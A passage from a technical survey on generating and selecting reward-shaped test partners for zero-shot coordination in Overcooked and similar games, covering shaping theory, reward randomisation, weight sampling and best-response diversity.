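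Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how a bonus that cancels out can still affect learning. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action in each state will bring. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The bonus therefore acts like an initial estimate of which states are promising. An agent learning alone can correct a wrong estimate, given enough experience. In a team, the initial estimates affect what the agent tries, its teammate adapts to that, and the two may already share a convention by the time the estimates are accurate. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds when several agents learn at once.

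### Why bonuses for events do not cancel out

The shaped partners in this kind of test usually receive a bonus for an event, such as picking up a dish, and keep the full bonus when its effect disappears. The bonus w in the Pass/Carry game is of this kind. Both choices end the game, so a potential-based bonus would have to be the same for both.

Event bonuses also depend on who acts. The cook who places an onion in the pot gets the bonus. A potential that counts the onions in the pot rises by the same amount whichever cook adds them, so it gives neither cook a reason to specialise. Rewarding the individual cook helps produce cooks who prefer different jobs, but it also means the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

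The size of the bonus determines whether the lack of a guarantee causes trouble. In the ROTATE study, Wang and colleagues trained all their methods in Overcooked with bonuses of 0.1 points for picking up an onion, 0.5 for placing it in a pot, 0.1 for picking up a plate and 1 for collecting the soup. A cook who does all the work for one soup earns 2.9 points in bonuses and 20 for delivering it.

Suppose a cook ignored the soup and instead picked up an onion and put it down again every two timesteps. If every pick-up counted, 200 of them in a 400-step game would earn 20 points at a weight of 0.1, as much as one soup. At a weight of 2, they would earn 400 points, as much as 20 soups, which is about twice what good pairs deliver in Counter Circuit. A reward-maximising learner would then keep picking up onions and putting them down. Designers can prevent some of this by rewarding an event only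 under certain conditions, as Carroll and colleagues did when they rewarded picking up a dish only while soup was cooking.

Bonuses for position carry a similar risk. Powell and colleagues include rewards for being close to a pot, the dish dispenser and soup, with weights from 0 to 10. If a cook receives such a reward at every timestep, it can keep accumulating reward by standing beside the pot. A potential-based version would give the cook a positive reward for approaching the pot and a negative reward for leaving it.

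A bonus without the theorem's guarantee can still be harmless. In the Pass/Carry game, for example, any w between −10 and 8 leaves both conventions stable. But without a proof, the tester has to check each partner's competence after training.

### What fading out the bonus does

Many researchers shrink the bonuses to zero before training ends, so the agent finishes training on the base reward alone. This tends to remove behaviour that only the bonus made worthwhile. For example, a cook that repeatedly picks up onions and puts them down gets no reward for it once the bonus reaches zero. If it still tries other actions occasionally, it can rediscover delivering soup.

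A settled convention usually outlasts the bonus that produced it. For example, when the penalty disappears for the two cooks who learned to carry with w = −2, Pass becomes the better convention, earning 10 points instead of 8. But a cook who tries it alone still drops from 8 to 0, so both continue to carry.

The outcome, however, depends on when the penalty is removed, because removing it lowers the tipping point from 0.556 to 0.444. If q has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.48 by then, Pass becomes the better choice, and learning reverses and ends at Pass. If q has already fallen to 0.3, the cooks stay with Carry. Bonuses that fade too early can therefore leave a tester with a set of partners that all play alike.

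The simplest way to remove a bonus is to switch abruptly to the original reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* after training agents on altered rewards, because a policy that is stable under an altered reward may not be stable under the original. They found it much safer to keep the policy fixed at first and retrain only the network that predicts future reward, until its predictions fitted the original reward.

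The extra training can also change the habits that make an agent useful as a test partner. In a simplified version of the online game *Agar.io*, where players grow by eating smaller cells, it raised the average reward from 3.8 to 4.3, but the agents hunted alone more often and together slightly less. In a grid game called Monster-Hunt, agents could catch a monster together by waiting for it in one place or, more efficiently, by chasing it side by side. After the extra training, the selected agents always ended up chasing. That is good for someone who wants the best policy, but it leaves a tester without partners that wait.

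The weights in the ZSC-Eval formula stay constant, so its partners keep their preferences throughout training and may give up some base reward for their bonus. Dividing the ego agent's return by the best-response return adjusts its score for a partner's limits, but it cannot make a partner that hardly cooperates useful for evaluation.

### Reward randomisation in the stag hunt

Tang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that changing the reward can lead agents to strategies they rarely find when only the random seed changes. In their method, which they call reward randomisation, they draw several reward functions at random, train a pair of agents on each, and then evaluate all the pairs on the original reward.

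They start with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes two people to catch, and a hare. In one version, each receives 4 points if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt a hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter receives 3 and the stag hunter loses 10. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, but hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the other hunter does the same is above 11/12, or about 0.92. The calculation is the same as for Pass and Carry, but the tipping point is far less favourable.

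Self-play therefore seldom finds the better outcome. Tang and colleagues proved an upper limit on its chance of success when both hunters start from random probabilities. The limit is 16% for the version above and 2% if the lone stag hunter loses 100 points instead of 10. In their experiments, a standard learning algorithm also rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the possible loss grew.

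Randomising the rewards removes this obstacle. If all four payoffs come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, each training run has at least a 40% chance of producing the stag strategy, however large the loss in the original game. Ten runs have at least a 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, chance of producing it at least once.

This result does not carry over directly to shaped partners, because Tang and colleagues replaced the payoffs entirely, while shaping adds a bonus to the base reward. But a bonus can have the same effect. In the version with a loss of 10, hunters who start at 0.5 would move towards the stag if choosing it earned a bonus of more than 5 points. Both outcomes would remain stable for any bonus below 11, so a bonus between 5 and 11 points would change which outcome these hunters reach without removing the other.

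The method also worked in longer games. In Escalation, two agents earn a point each for stepping onto a lit square together. An agent that steps there alone receives a penalty that grows with the number of steps they have already taken together. Training without the penalty was enough for agents to learn the best strategy for the original game. In a version of *Agar.io* with no penalty for losing mass, Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the other player and how much the players shared their rewards.

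| Bonus for eating the other player | Rewards | Strategy that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Shared | The smaller player waits in a corner for the larger one to eat it |
| Half | Shared | The players take turns giving up part of their mass |
| None | Separate | The players hunt together and also exchange mass |

Ordinary training on the original reward produced no cooperative strategy in this version. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment with only three seeds and note that the strategy in the second row emerged by chance. The table is therefore good evidence that different rewards can lead to very different behaviour, but not that a given set of weights will reliably produce a given strategy.

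### Circling and passing in Counter Circuit

In Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, the cooks can walk around a long central counter or pass ingredients across it. To test ROTATE, Wang and colleagues trained three partners that walk counterclockwise around the counter and another three with extra reward for passing onions across it. The numbers are estimates of the highest base reward any teammate can earn with each partner.

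| Partner | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the counter | 213.1 | 200.9 | 199.4 | 204.5 |
| Shaped to pass onions | 136.6 | 115.9 | 170.0 | 140.8 |

With a circling partner, an ego agent has to keep moving in the same direction, while with a passing partner it has to collect onions from the counter or put them there. An ego agent that knows only one of these routines will probably do badly with half of the partners.

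The passing partners also have lower ceilings, by roughly three soups per game. The bonus may have led them to pass onions when another action would have served the team better, or they may have learned a less productive convention. The best responses to these partners may also have been harder to train, in which case the true ceilings are higher than reported. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

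The six partners are also not a controlled experiment. The researchers built them to test ego agents and removed candidates that added no variety to the pool. The remaining partners therefore can't show how often an unshaped partner would have learned to pass, or how often the bonus failed to have its intended effect. Measuring those rates would require training many seeds with and without the bonus, and counting the conventions in every run before removing any partners.

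### Different weights, same behaviour

Reward functions can vary continuously even when only a few conventions work. In the Pass/Carry game, training that starts from q = 0.5 leads to Pass for every w above −1 and to Carry for every w below −1. A tester who drew a hundred different values would still have only two kinds of partner. If most of the values were positive, nearly all the partners would pass.

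Tang and colleagues found that in larger games too, a population trained on random rewards typically contains just a few strategies. In one Monster-Hunt experiment, the policies they selected from eight sets of reward weights covered four strategies. Wang and colleagues point out in ZSC-Eval that two partners may also behave differently but call for much the same response. Testing an ego agent with the second partner then adds little.

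When several test partners play alike, their shared convention gets extra weight in the average score. The project page of *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, the paper that introduced HSP, suggests that training with many similar biased partners can also make an agent worse at cooperating with new partners.

The same reward weights can also produce different conventions. In Monster-Hunt, one set of weights usually led agents to wait for the monster but occasionally led them to chase it. A partner's behaviour therefore depends on both its weights and its seed, and testers can't identify its convention from either one. They have to examine how the trained partners behave when selecting them.

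### Unfamiliar states can look like a clash of conventions

A low score with a shaped partner does not prove that the agents' conventions clashed, because the partner may have led the ego agent into states it had never seen.

Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. There are twice as many bulbs as buttons. Whichever button Alice presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can see the bulb and guess correctly without the two agreeing on a button. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs separately, each Bob learned only the bulbs its own Alice used and failed with the other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten.

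Gessler and colleagues applied the same idea when they varied the starting states in their kitchen experiment. They conclude from the experiment that poor coverage of states, more than incompatible strategies, explains most failures with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked. The figures support this well for Forced Coordination but less well for Coordination Ring, where the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 118 points to 71 and the cooks still had to agree on a direction. The varied starting states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test. A partner trained with shaped rewards outside that group could lead an agent into states that its training did not cover.

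Training from varied starting states helped much less in some of the new kitchens, where only one cook can see which recipe to prepare and has to communicate it to the other. In one ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained from the usual starting states scored −12 in cross-play and agents trained from varied ones scored −16, although both groups averaged about 165 in self-play. Self-play agents had invented private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a certain counter, and training from more varied states could not teach an unfamiliar partner what those signals meant.

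A tester can check for the simpler problem by adding a partner that follows the ego agent's own convention with slightly different timing. If the ego agent fails with that partner too, a clash of conventions cannot be the cause.

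## Training a pool of partners from random shaping weights

To build a pool of shaped partners, a tester lists the events to reward, sets limits on the weights, draws a set of weights for each partner, trains the partners, freezes them and records every choice. A mistake at one of these steps rarely stops the training, but it usually produces partners that idle, get in the way or all play alike. An ego agent's scores with such partners are a poor measure of its ability to coordinate.

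### The origin of the method

The idea comes from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which calls the method Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). They built a kitchen in which cooks could make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomato soup took many extra steps. When they trained partners on the base reward with Fictitious Co-Play, every partner cooked only onion soup. The resulting ego agent ignored a teammate who fetched tomatoes and spoiled the tomato soup by adding onions.

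Training more partners on the same reward would probably not have helped, because onion soup was the better choice under that reward. Yu and colleagues instead gave one player in each training pair a hidden reward, a weighted sum of events, while the other player received the task's own reward. They drew the weights at random, trained a pair for each draw, and used the players with hidden rewards as training partners for their ego agent.

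They also proved that for any policy that does not adapt to its teammate, some hidden reward makes it part of a Nash equilibrium. This is weaker support for random weights than it sounds, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere already meets the condition. Every policy is then equally good for the player who receives that reward. The proof therefore can't show that random weights on a short list of events will reproduce the habits of real partners.

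Wang and colleagues adapted HSP's code, which produces partners for training, to produce partners for testing in ZSC-Eval. They kept the base reward in each partner's own training reward to discourage sabotage, and they limited how many events could carry a weight.

### Listing events and setting bounds

An event must be something that the simulator can detect and that a competent partner might favour or avoid. These are the weights that ZSC-Eval allows in Overcooked.

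| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Placing an ingredient in a pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −20, 0 |
| Standing still for one timestep | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Base reward (multiplier) | 0.1, 1 |

Putting an item on a counter and taking it back always have a weight of 0, so a cook gains nothing by repeatedly putting down and picking up the same onion. It could still earn 10 points for each fresh onion it took and left on a counter, but only until it ran out of space. But no partner receives a bonus for passing onions across a counter, one of the main conventions in Counter Circuit, so that habit has to arise indirectly. A tester can find such gaps by counting all events in the partners' games, including those without a weight.

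Other tasks need their own lists of events and weights. For a football scenario with three attackers, ZSC-Eval uses weights of −5, 0 or 1 for passing, catching and shooting, and multiplies the reward for a goal by 1 or 5.

Each Overcooked weight is capped at 20 points, the value of one soup, but the cap doesn't limit how much a repeated event can earn over a whole game. A cook who stands still for 400 timesteps at 0.1 points each earns 40 points, as much as two soups. If the same cook's base reward is multiplied by 0.1, each soup is worth only 2 points to it, and standing still earns as much as 20 soups. This cook will probably leave most of the work to its teammate. Before training, a tester should therefore multiply each weight by the number of times the event could occur in a game and compare the result with the base reward of a good team.

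The multiplier of 0.1 also weakens the rule that a partner always keeps the base reward. With a weight of −20 for delivering soup, a partner with the full base reward breaks even when it delivers a soup and gains 20 points when its teammate does. A partner with a tenth of the base reward loses 18 points when it delivers and gains only 2 when its teammate does. Both have reason to leave serving to their teammate, but the second has little reason to help with anything else either.

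Penalties can safely be larger than bonuses in one respect, because an agent cannot gain by repeating an event that loses it points. But a large penalty can make a partner refuse a job that nobody else can do. In Forced Coordination, only the cook on the right can reach the pots. If this cook loses 20 points for each ingredient it places, it loses 60 points on a soup that earns it at most 20, so its best policy is never to cook. In Counter Circuit, the same penalty may produce a cook who leaves the pots to its teammate. The bounds therefore have to suit the layout and the seat. If many candidates never deliver a soup, the penalties are probably too large.

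ZSC-Eval also allows at most three non-zero weights per partner. The six adjustable events in the table have 864 possible combinations, and a combination drawn at random has four non-zero weights on average. If the multiplier on the base reward does not count towards the limit, 274 combinations remain. Partners with few preferences are easier to describe, for example as a cook who avoids dishes and likes filling pots. With many preferences, the bonuses may offset one another or together outweigh the base reward. The limit is a practical choice, since real partners may well have more than three preferences. If the limit is too strict or the weights are too small, most partners will play like agents trained on the base reward alone.

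### Drawing the weights

Powell and colleagues compared four ways of choosing ten sets of six weights, with each weight between 0 and 10. They used these sets to train ego agents, and drew the weights of their test partners at random. Their comparison therefore shows which sets are useful for training an ego agent, but not which method produces the best test partners.

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which draws each weight independently, with every value in the range equally likely. It is easy to reproduce and prevents the designer from choosing individual partners. In a small pool, however, the draws can cluster by chance and leave part of the range unsampled.

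Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For a pool of four partners and two weights between 0 and 10, the tester proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the range of each weight into four equal parts: 0 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10.
2. Draw one value from each part. Suppose the onion weights are 1.2, 4.1, 5.8 and 9.3, and the serving weights are 0.7, 3.6, 6.9 and 8.2.
3. Shuffle the serving weights, here into the order 6.9, 0.7, 8.2, 3.6, and pair them with the onion weights.

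| Partner | Onion weight | Serving weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| D | 9.3 | 3.6 |

Each quarter of each weight's range now contains exactly one value. With four independent uniform draws, this would happen for a given weight only about 9% of the time (4!/4⁴).

Latin hypercube sampling spreads out each weight separately but does not cover every combination. The two ranges form 16 pairs of quarters, and four partners can occupy only four of them. In one shuffle out of 12, the two weights also rise together across the partners or move in exactly opposite directions, so the tester should check the pairs and reshuffle if this happens. The method also gives almost every partner a non-zero weight on every event. A tester who wants each partner to have at most three preferences should first choose each partner's events and then spread the weights within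 each event.

The average of each weight can reveal a faulty Latin hypercube sample. With ten partners and a range of 0 to 10, each tenth of the range contains one value of each weight, so the average must lie between 4.5 and 5.5. Powell and colleagues report averages of 3.5, 3.8 and 5.9 for three of the six weights in their Latin hypercube sets. Complete samples of ten can't produce these averages, so either the sampler or the published table probably contains an error.

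Powell and colleagues' third method uses a small neural network to predict how much base reward a set of weights will lead to. They trained it on 41 sets with known results, used it to score 1,000 random sets, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Forty-one examples are very few for a network with about 770 adjustable parameters. The selected sets led to some of the best ego agents, but they were also the least varied. They covered an average of 63% of each weight's range, compared with 92% for uniform sampling and 97% for the Latin hypercube. Their average weights for placing ingredients, picking up dishes and picking up soup were all above 9 out of 10, so a test pool chosen this way would consist largely of partners with the same three strong preferences.

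For the fourth method, the researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 results and the environment's code, and asked for ten sets of weights that would perform well and lead to different policies. Its sets covered 83% of the range. A language model can apply general knowledge of cooking tasks, for instance by pairing a strong preference for filling pots with a weak one for serving. But its reasoning may not match how the weights affect training, and another run or a newer model may choose different sets.

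Uniform or Latin hypercube sampling is the better choice for test partners because the tester can publish the sampling rule before training, and neither method favours weights that worked well in earlier runs. Latin hypercube sampling is the better of the two when the pool is small.

### Listing every combination instead

A tester can also avoid sampling, as Yang and colleagues did for a burrito kitchen in which each agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it. They followed a protocol from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) by Li, Shi and colleagues, who introduced TALENTS, an agent that estimates its partner's strategy during play. An earlier paper on TALENTS, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), gives boiling rice and washing dishes as examples of behaviour to reward in such partners.

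Yang and colleagues sorted nine behaviours into three groups.

| Behaviours in the group | Penalty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Plating ingredients, washing plates, delivering dishes | −30 | +20 |
| Chopping ingredients, potting rice, grilling meat or mushrooms | −30 | +20 |
| Taking mushrooms, rice or meat from a dispenser | −15 | +10 |

Each partner has either a penalty or a bonus for each of the three behaviours in one group, and no special preference about the other six. This gives 2³ = 8 partners per group, or 24 per layout across the three groups.

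The size of the penalties makes sense given the game's rewards. A dish with two ingredients earns 60 points before tips, and each agent receives half. A partner with a weight of −30 for delivering therefore breaks even if it delivers the dish itself and gains 30 points if its teammate does.

Listing all the combinations avoids random sampling and makes the pool easy to describe. But no partner has preferences from two groups, such as a dislike of washing plates together with a liking for chopping. Combining all nine behaviours freely would require 2⁹ = 512 partners. Three of the 24 candidates have a penalty for every behaviour in their group, so they may avoid a whole stage of the work.

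For Overcooked, Yang and colleagues added an entry for tomatoes to the ZSC-Eval list, allowed at most three non-zero preferences, and drew 60 candidates. In both environments, they kept 12 partners per layout for the test.

### Training the partner with a teammate

In ZSC-Eval, each partner learns alongside a teammate that receives only the base reward. Both learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, while limiting how much each update changes the policy.

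For each candidate, the tester then does the following:

1. Draw a set of weights.
2. Create an untrained partner and an untrained teammate.
3. Have them play together, and update the partner on the shaped reward and the teammate on the base reward.
4. Continue until the training budget runs out, then save both policies.
5. Discard the pair if it cannot deliver a soup.

If training succeeds, the two policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The teammate is then an approximate best response to the partner, meaning it could earn little or no more base reward by changing its behaviour alone. One training run therefore provides both a test partner and a first estimate of the highest return any teammate can achieve with that partner.

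That estimate can be well off for an individual partner. In the ROTATE study, Wang and colleagues trained new best responses to five Counter Circuit partners, using twice the original budget. ROTATE had generated these partners to expose an ego agent's weaknesses, not by shaping their rewards. The new best responses earned only 0.9 points more on average than the teammates from the original training, but the difference for individual partners ranged from 29.1 points less to 23.4 points more. ZSC-Eval trains best responses again after the final partners have been chosen, and a tester should do the same.

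The alternative is to give both players the shaped reward and train them as a team. The ROTATE researchers trained their onion-passing partners this way, through self-play. Powell and colleagues trained their test partners with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

What a partner learns depends on whether it alone receives the shaping bonus or its teammate does too. Suppose a cook earns a bonus of 3 points for every onion it places in a pot. If only the partner receives the bonus, its teammate's reward doesn't depend on who places the onions, so the partner can take over the pots while the teammate learns to serve. If each cook receives a bonus for its own onions, both have an incentive to fill the pots, and they may share the job or compete for it. The same weight then produces a less specialised partner.

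Team training helps with habits that need two cooks. Passing onions across a counter works only if someone collects them on the other side, and a pair learns this convention more easily when both cooks receive a bonus for it. But the other member of the team has learned to maximise the shaped reward, so it may not be a best response when performance is measured in soups. The tester must therefore train a separate best response.

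The tester must either train each partner in both seats or use a separate partner for each seat. Otherwise, a poor result in one seat may only mean that the partner never trained on that side of the kitchen.

### Recognising a bad partner

A partner that repeats an event just to collect its bonus earns increasing shaped reward during training while its base reward stays flat or falls. The tester should record the two rewards separately and count how often each event occurs. If an event happens far more often than the number of soups requires (ten soups need only 30 onions, for example), the tester should lower its weight or reward it only when it helps the task.

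Obstruction is harder to spot, because a partner can work well with its own teammate and still block everyone else. ROTATE gives the example of a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one person wide. If anyone comes too close, the robot stops for the rest of the game. The robot's best-response partner keeps its distance, so the pair does well, but an unfamiliar cook who comes too close once can never finish another dish. This behaviour could come from a reward that puts safety first rather than one that encourages harm.

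One way to look for such partners is to make the best response act at random part of the time. Wang and colleagues did this with ROTATE's partners in Counter Circuit.

| Share of random actions | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0% | 140.6 |
| 20% | 136.0 |
| 40% | 116.8 |
| 60% | 83.5 |
| 100% | 16.3 |

The gradual decline suggests that the partners do not generally stop cooperating after a small deviation. But an average over many partners can hide one that stops, so a tester should plot each partner separately. A sudden drop at a low share of random actions is a reason to watch that partner's games.

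Near-duplicates are common even when training works as intended, and Yu and colleagues found many in their pools. The usual remedy is to train more partners than the test needs. ZSC-Eval generates up to 194 candidates and keeps at most 30, and Yang and colleagues keep 12 of 24 or 12 of 60. If nearly all candidates have similar event counts, drawing more from the same range is unlikely to help much, so the tester should first try wider bounds or different events.

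Within one layout, all partners should train for the same number of timesteps, because unequal training can make a lack of skill look like a preference. A partner trained for a third as long as another may leave soups in the pot because it has not yet learned to serve them, whatever its weights are. Training should also last long enough for the slowest learners to level off, since a partner with heavy penalties may need longer to discover that delivering soup is worthwhile. The time needed varies by layout, and the settings ROTATE used for training partners allow 1 million timesteps in Cramped Room and 3 million in Counter Circuit. If the test is meant to include beginners, the tester should save early versions of trained partners and report them as a separate group.

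### Freezing and publishing the pool

After training, the tester freezes each partner's policy so that every ego agent is tested with the same one. The tester must also decide whether the partner always takes its most likely action or samples from its action probabilities. Sampling can prevent two agents from blocking each other forever, but it adds randomness to the scores. If a partner has memory, the tester should clear it before every episode.

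Other researchers need the following to repeat the test:

- the code that defines each event, and the permitted weights
- the weights of every candidate, including those the tester discarded and the reasons
- the random seed for drawing the weights and the seed of each training run
- the training budget and settings, including who received the shaped reward and whether it faded during training
- the frozen partners and their best responses
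- the environment's code, including what each agent can see and do

Neither the shaping weights nor the frozen policies are enough on their own to reuse the pool. The same weights can lead to different conventions with different seeds, and a partner that sees a 7 × 7 area can't simply play in a version of the game that presents the kitchen differently.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reused the burrito environment and training code published with TALENTS, including the way agents perceive the kitchen and a set of 27 high-level actions. This allowed it to compare TALENTS with GAMMA, another method that generates its own training partners, without differences in the environment or basic learning algorithm affecting the result.

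Publishing the frozen partners also lets others train on them, after which those partners are no longer held out. Yang and colleagues kept all their test partners, saved versions and reward weights out of ego-agent training, but a later team might not. A tester who has the generating code can draw new weights and seeds and train a fresh pool by the same rules.

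## Selecting partners that are competent, different and held out

Training usually produces more candidates than a test needs. Some of them never help deliver a soup, and many of the others play alike. The tester therefore checks whether each candidate is competent, then whether it plays differently from the others in the pool. Finally, the tester makes sure that nobody has used the chosen partners to train or tune an ego agent.

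### The competence threshold

A partner is competent if some policy can reach a return of at least K with it. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong et al., 2023), which introduced BRDiv, calls such partners feasible. An expert sets K and can lower it to admit more partners. A partner needs only one good teammate to meet this condition, so it may still do badly with most agents. A stricter rule, such as a minimum average return with unfamiliar agents, would remove partners with unusual conventions, which are the ones the test needs most.

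ZSC-Eval sets a very low threshold, excluding a candidate only if it cannot complete a delivery with its best response. A partner that completes one soup in 400 timesteps would pass, and an ego agent's score with it would depend on whether that soup was delivered in time. The partners in the ROTATE study are far more capable. The weakest is a hand-written agent in the Forced Coordination kitchen, and the best known teammate for this agent still earns 81.2 points, or about four soups.

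A reasonable K is a fixed share, such as a third, of the average score of ordinary self-play pairs in the same kitchen. The self-play pairs of Gessler and colleagues averaged 163 points in Counter Circuit, which would put K at about 54. The tester should state the share before training any partners.

Because the best response is only an approximation, this check can confirm that a partner is competent but cannot prove that it is incompetent. If the trained teammate falls short of K, its training may have failed, so the tester should train a second teammate with a new seed before discarding the partner.

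### Partners that obstruct

A partner can reach K with its best response and still obstruct everyone else, like the robot chef that stops permanently when someone comes too close. In ROTATE's terms, it is competent from the start of the game but not from the situations that unfamiliar partners lead it into.

Partners easily learn to sabotage the team if training rewards them for other agents' failures. The ROTATE paper demonstrates this with a game of up to five rounds, in which two players each choose H, T or S. If either chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends. One group of partners was trained to maximise the gap between their best response's earnings and the ego agent's, counted from the start of the game. They chose S with a probability near 1 in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Partners trained with ROTATE, which also rewards them for remaining useful in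 later situations, almost never chose it. Shaped partners have no incentive to make others fail, but they can learn similar behaviour by accident.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) point out in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that an agent can learn to work with an obstructive partner only if it happens to repeat the actions of the partner's intended teammate. Success with such a partner in a test is largely luck. Suppose one ego agent has a normalised return of 0.80 with nine ordinary partners and another has 0.60. If both score 0.05 with three obstructive partners, their averages over all 12 are 0.61 and 0.46, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. If the weaker agent instead happens to keep its distance from the obstructive partners and scores 0.80 with them, its average rises to 0.65, higher than the stronger agent's 0.61.

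Low scores alone do not identify an obstructive partner, because an unfamiliar convention causes them too. The ROTATE researchers even consider low scores desirable as long as the partner stays competent, since they reveal a convention that the ego agent has yet to learn. The tester can separate the two cases with a handover:

1. Let the best response to some other partner play the first 200 timesteps with the candidate.
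2. Give its seat to the candidate's own best response for the remaining 200.
3. Compare the return from the second half with half of K.

If the return stays far below that mark after most handovers, the candidate doesn't recover from a stranger's mistakes. ROTATE can similarly switch teammates at a random timestep during training. It also trains the best response on these situations, and a tester should do the same. Otherwise the best response may fail because it has never seen a kitchen in that state.

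### Adding less skilled partners on purpose

Real teammates include beginners, so a tester may want some less skilled partners. ZSC-Eval adds earlier saved versions of the selected partners. It chooses each version so that the best response to the finished partner earns about half its usual return when paired with the earlier one.

That figure is a rough measure of skill because the best response learned to play with the finished partner. A teammate trained for the early version might earn more, so ZSC-Eval trains new best responses after adding the early versions.

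Early versions can fall below K, so they need their own, lower threshold. When Wang and colleagues split their partners at the median skill level, ego agents earned a smaller share of the attainable reward with the more skilled half. Adding early versions can therefore raise an agent's average score even though the agent has not changed.

### Why partners should need different best responses

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that earn a reward by reaching the same one of two landmarks. Partners may take very different routes to landmark A, but going to A is the best response to all of them. They call such differences superficial. An ego agent that always goes to A would get a perfect score with a pool of these partners but fail with any partner that goes to B. A pool of two partners, one for each landmark, would be a better test.

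The paper also offers some evidence that best responses are the right thing to compare. In a grid game with four rewarded corners, one rival method produced several partners that headed for the same corner, while BRDiv produced partners for all four. The researchers measured how strongly each set of training partners required different best responses. This measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the return that learners trained on the set earned with hand-written partners. In a second game, the correlation was 0.80. These figures concern training partners, but the same reasoning applies to test partners.

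Rahman, Cui and Stone describe an ideal test pool, which has one partner for each policy in a minimum coverage set. This set contains a best response to every possible partner, and removing any policy would leave some partner without one. Nobody can list the set for a game like Overcooked, so testers compare the best responses they have trained, either by their behaviour or by how well they work with other partners.

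### Comparing best responses by their events

ZSC-Eval compares what the best responses do. For each candidate i, θ_i lists how often each event occurs, on average, in the best response's play with that candidate. The similarity of two candidates is

M_ij = θ_i · θ_j

which multiplies the two counts for each event and adds up the results. These numbers form a square matrix M. (ZSC-Eval calls it K, the letter used above for the return threshold.) The Best Response Diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of its matrix. For two partners, this is

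det M = (θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

The result is zero when one list is a multiple of the other. For lists of a given length, it is largest when they share no events.

Suppose there are only two events, placing onions and serving soup, with counts scaled so that 1 is typical. The best response to partner A only places onions, so its list of counts is (1, 0). The best response to B only serves soup, so its list is (0, 1). The best response to C does some of both, and its list is (0.8, 0.6).

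| Pair | Calculation | Determinant | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 1 − 0² | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 1 × 1 − 0.8² | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B and C | 1 × 1 − 0.6² | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last column comes from determinantal sampling, which draws each set with probability proportional to its determinant. The three determinants add up to 2, so the set of A and B has a 1/2 chance of being drawn. ZSC-Eval repeats the draw many times and keeps the set with the highest determinant. Here, the chance that ten draws all miss the set of A and B is about 1 in 1,000.

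Yang and colleagues also select the set with the highest determinant. A computer can check all 2.7 million ways of choosing 12 partners from their 24 burrito candidates, but there are 1.4 trillion ways of choosing 12 from their 60 Overcooked candidates. A tester with that many candidates needs sampling or another approximate search.

The determinant is always zero when there are more partners than event types. A, B and C together score zero, for example, because C's list is 0.8 times A's plus 0.6 times B's. A set of 12 partners therefore needs at least 12 event types, and the nine behaviours that Yang and colleagues rewarded in the burrito kitchen would not be enough by themselves. If every possible set scores zero, the computer's selection depends on rounding errors. Counting more kinds of event or selecting fewer partners can prevent this. Scores for sets of different sizes are also not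 comparable, as Wang and colleagues note.

The second weakness is that lists with larger counts score higher. Suppose the best response to C does everything twice as often, so that its list becomes (1.6, 1.2). The pairs with C now score 1.44 and 2.56, while A and B still score 1. The chance of selecting A and B, whose best responses have nothing in common, falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the lowest of the three pairs. Frequent events, such as steps, also outweigh rare ones, such as deliveries. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each count by the highest count of that event among the candidates. A best response that does everything more often still has larger counts after this correction, so the tester should also divide each list by its length, √(θ · θ).

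More seriously, event counts in Overcooked can miss a convention completely. A cook who walks clockwise and one who walks counterclockwise may place the same number of onions and serve the same number of soups. Their event counts are then identical, so the pair scores zero for difference even though the two cooks need opposite responses from a partner. Counting steps in each direction would fix this case, but only a tester who already knew about the convention would think to count them.

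ZSC-Eval reports that its selected partners have more diverse best responses than partners selected by their own behaviour. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the comparison measures diversity with the same determinant that the selection maximised. A more informative result is that the selected partners used the counters more often in Coordination Ring.

### Swapping best responses between partners

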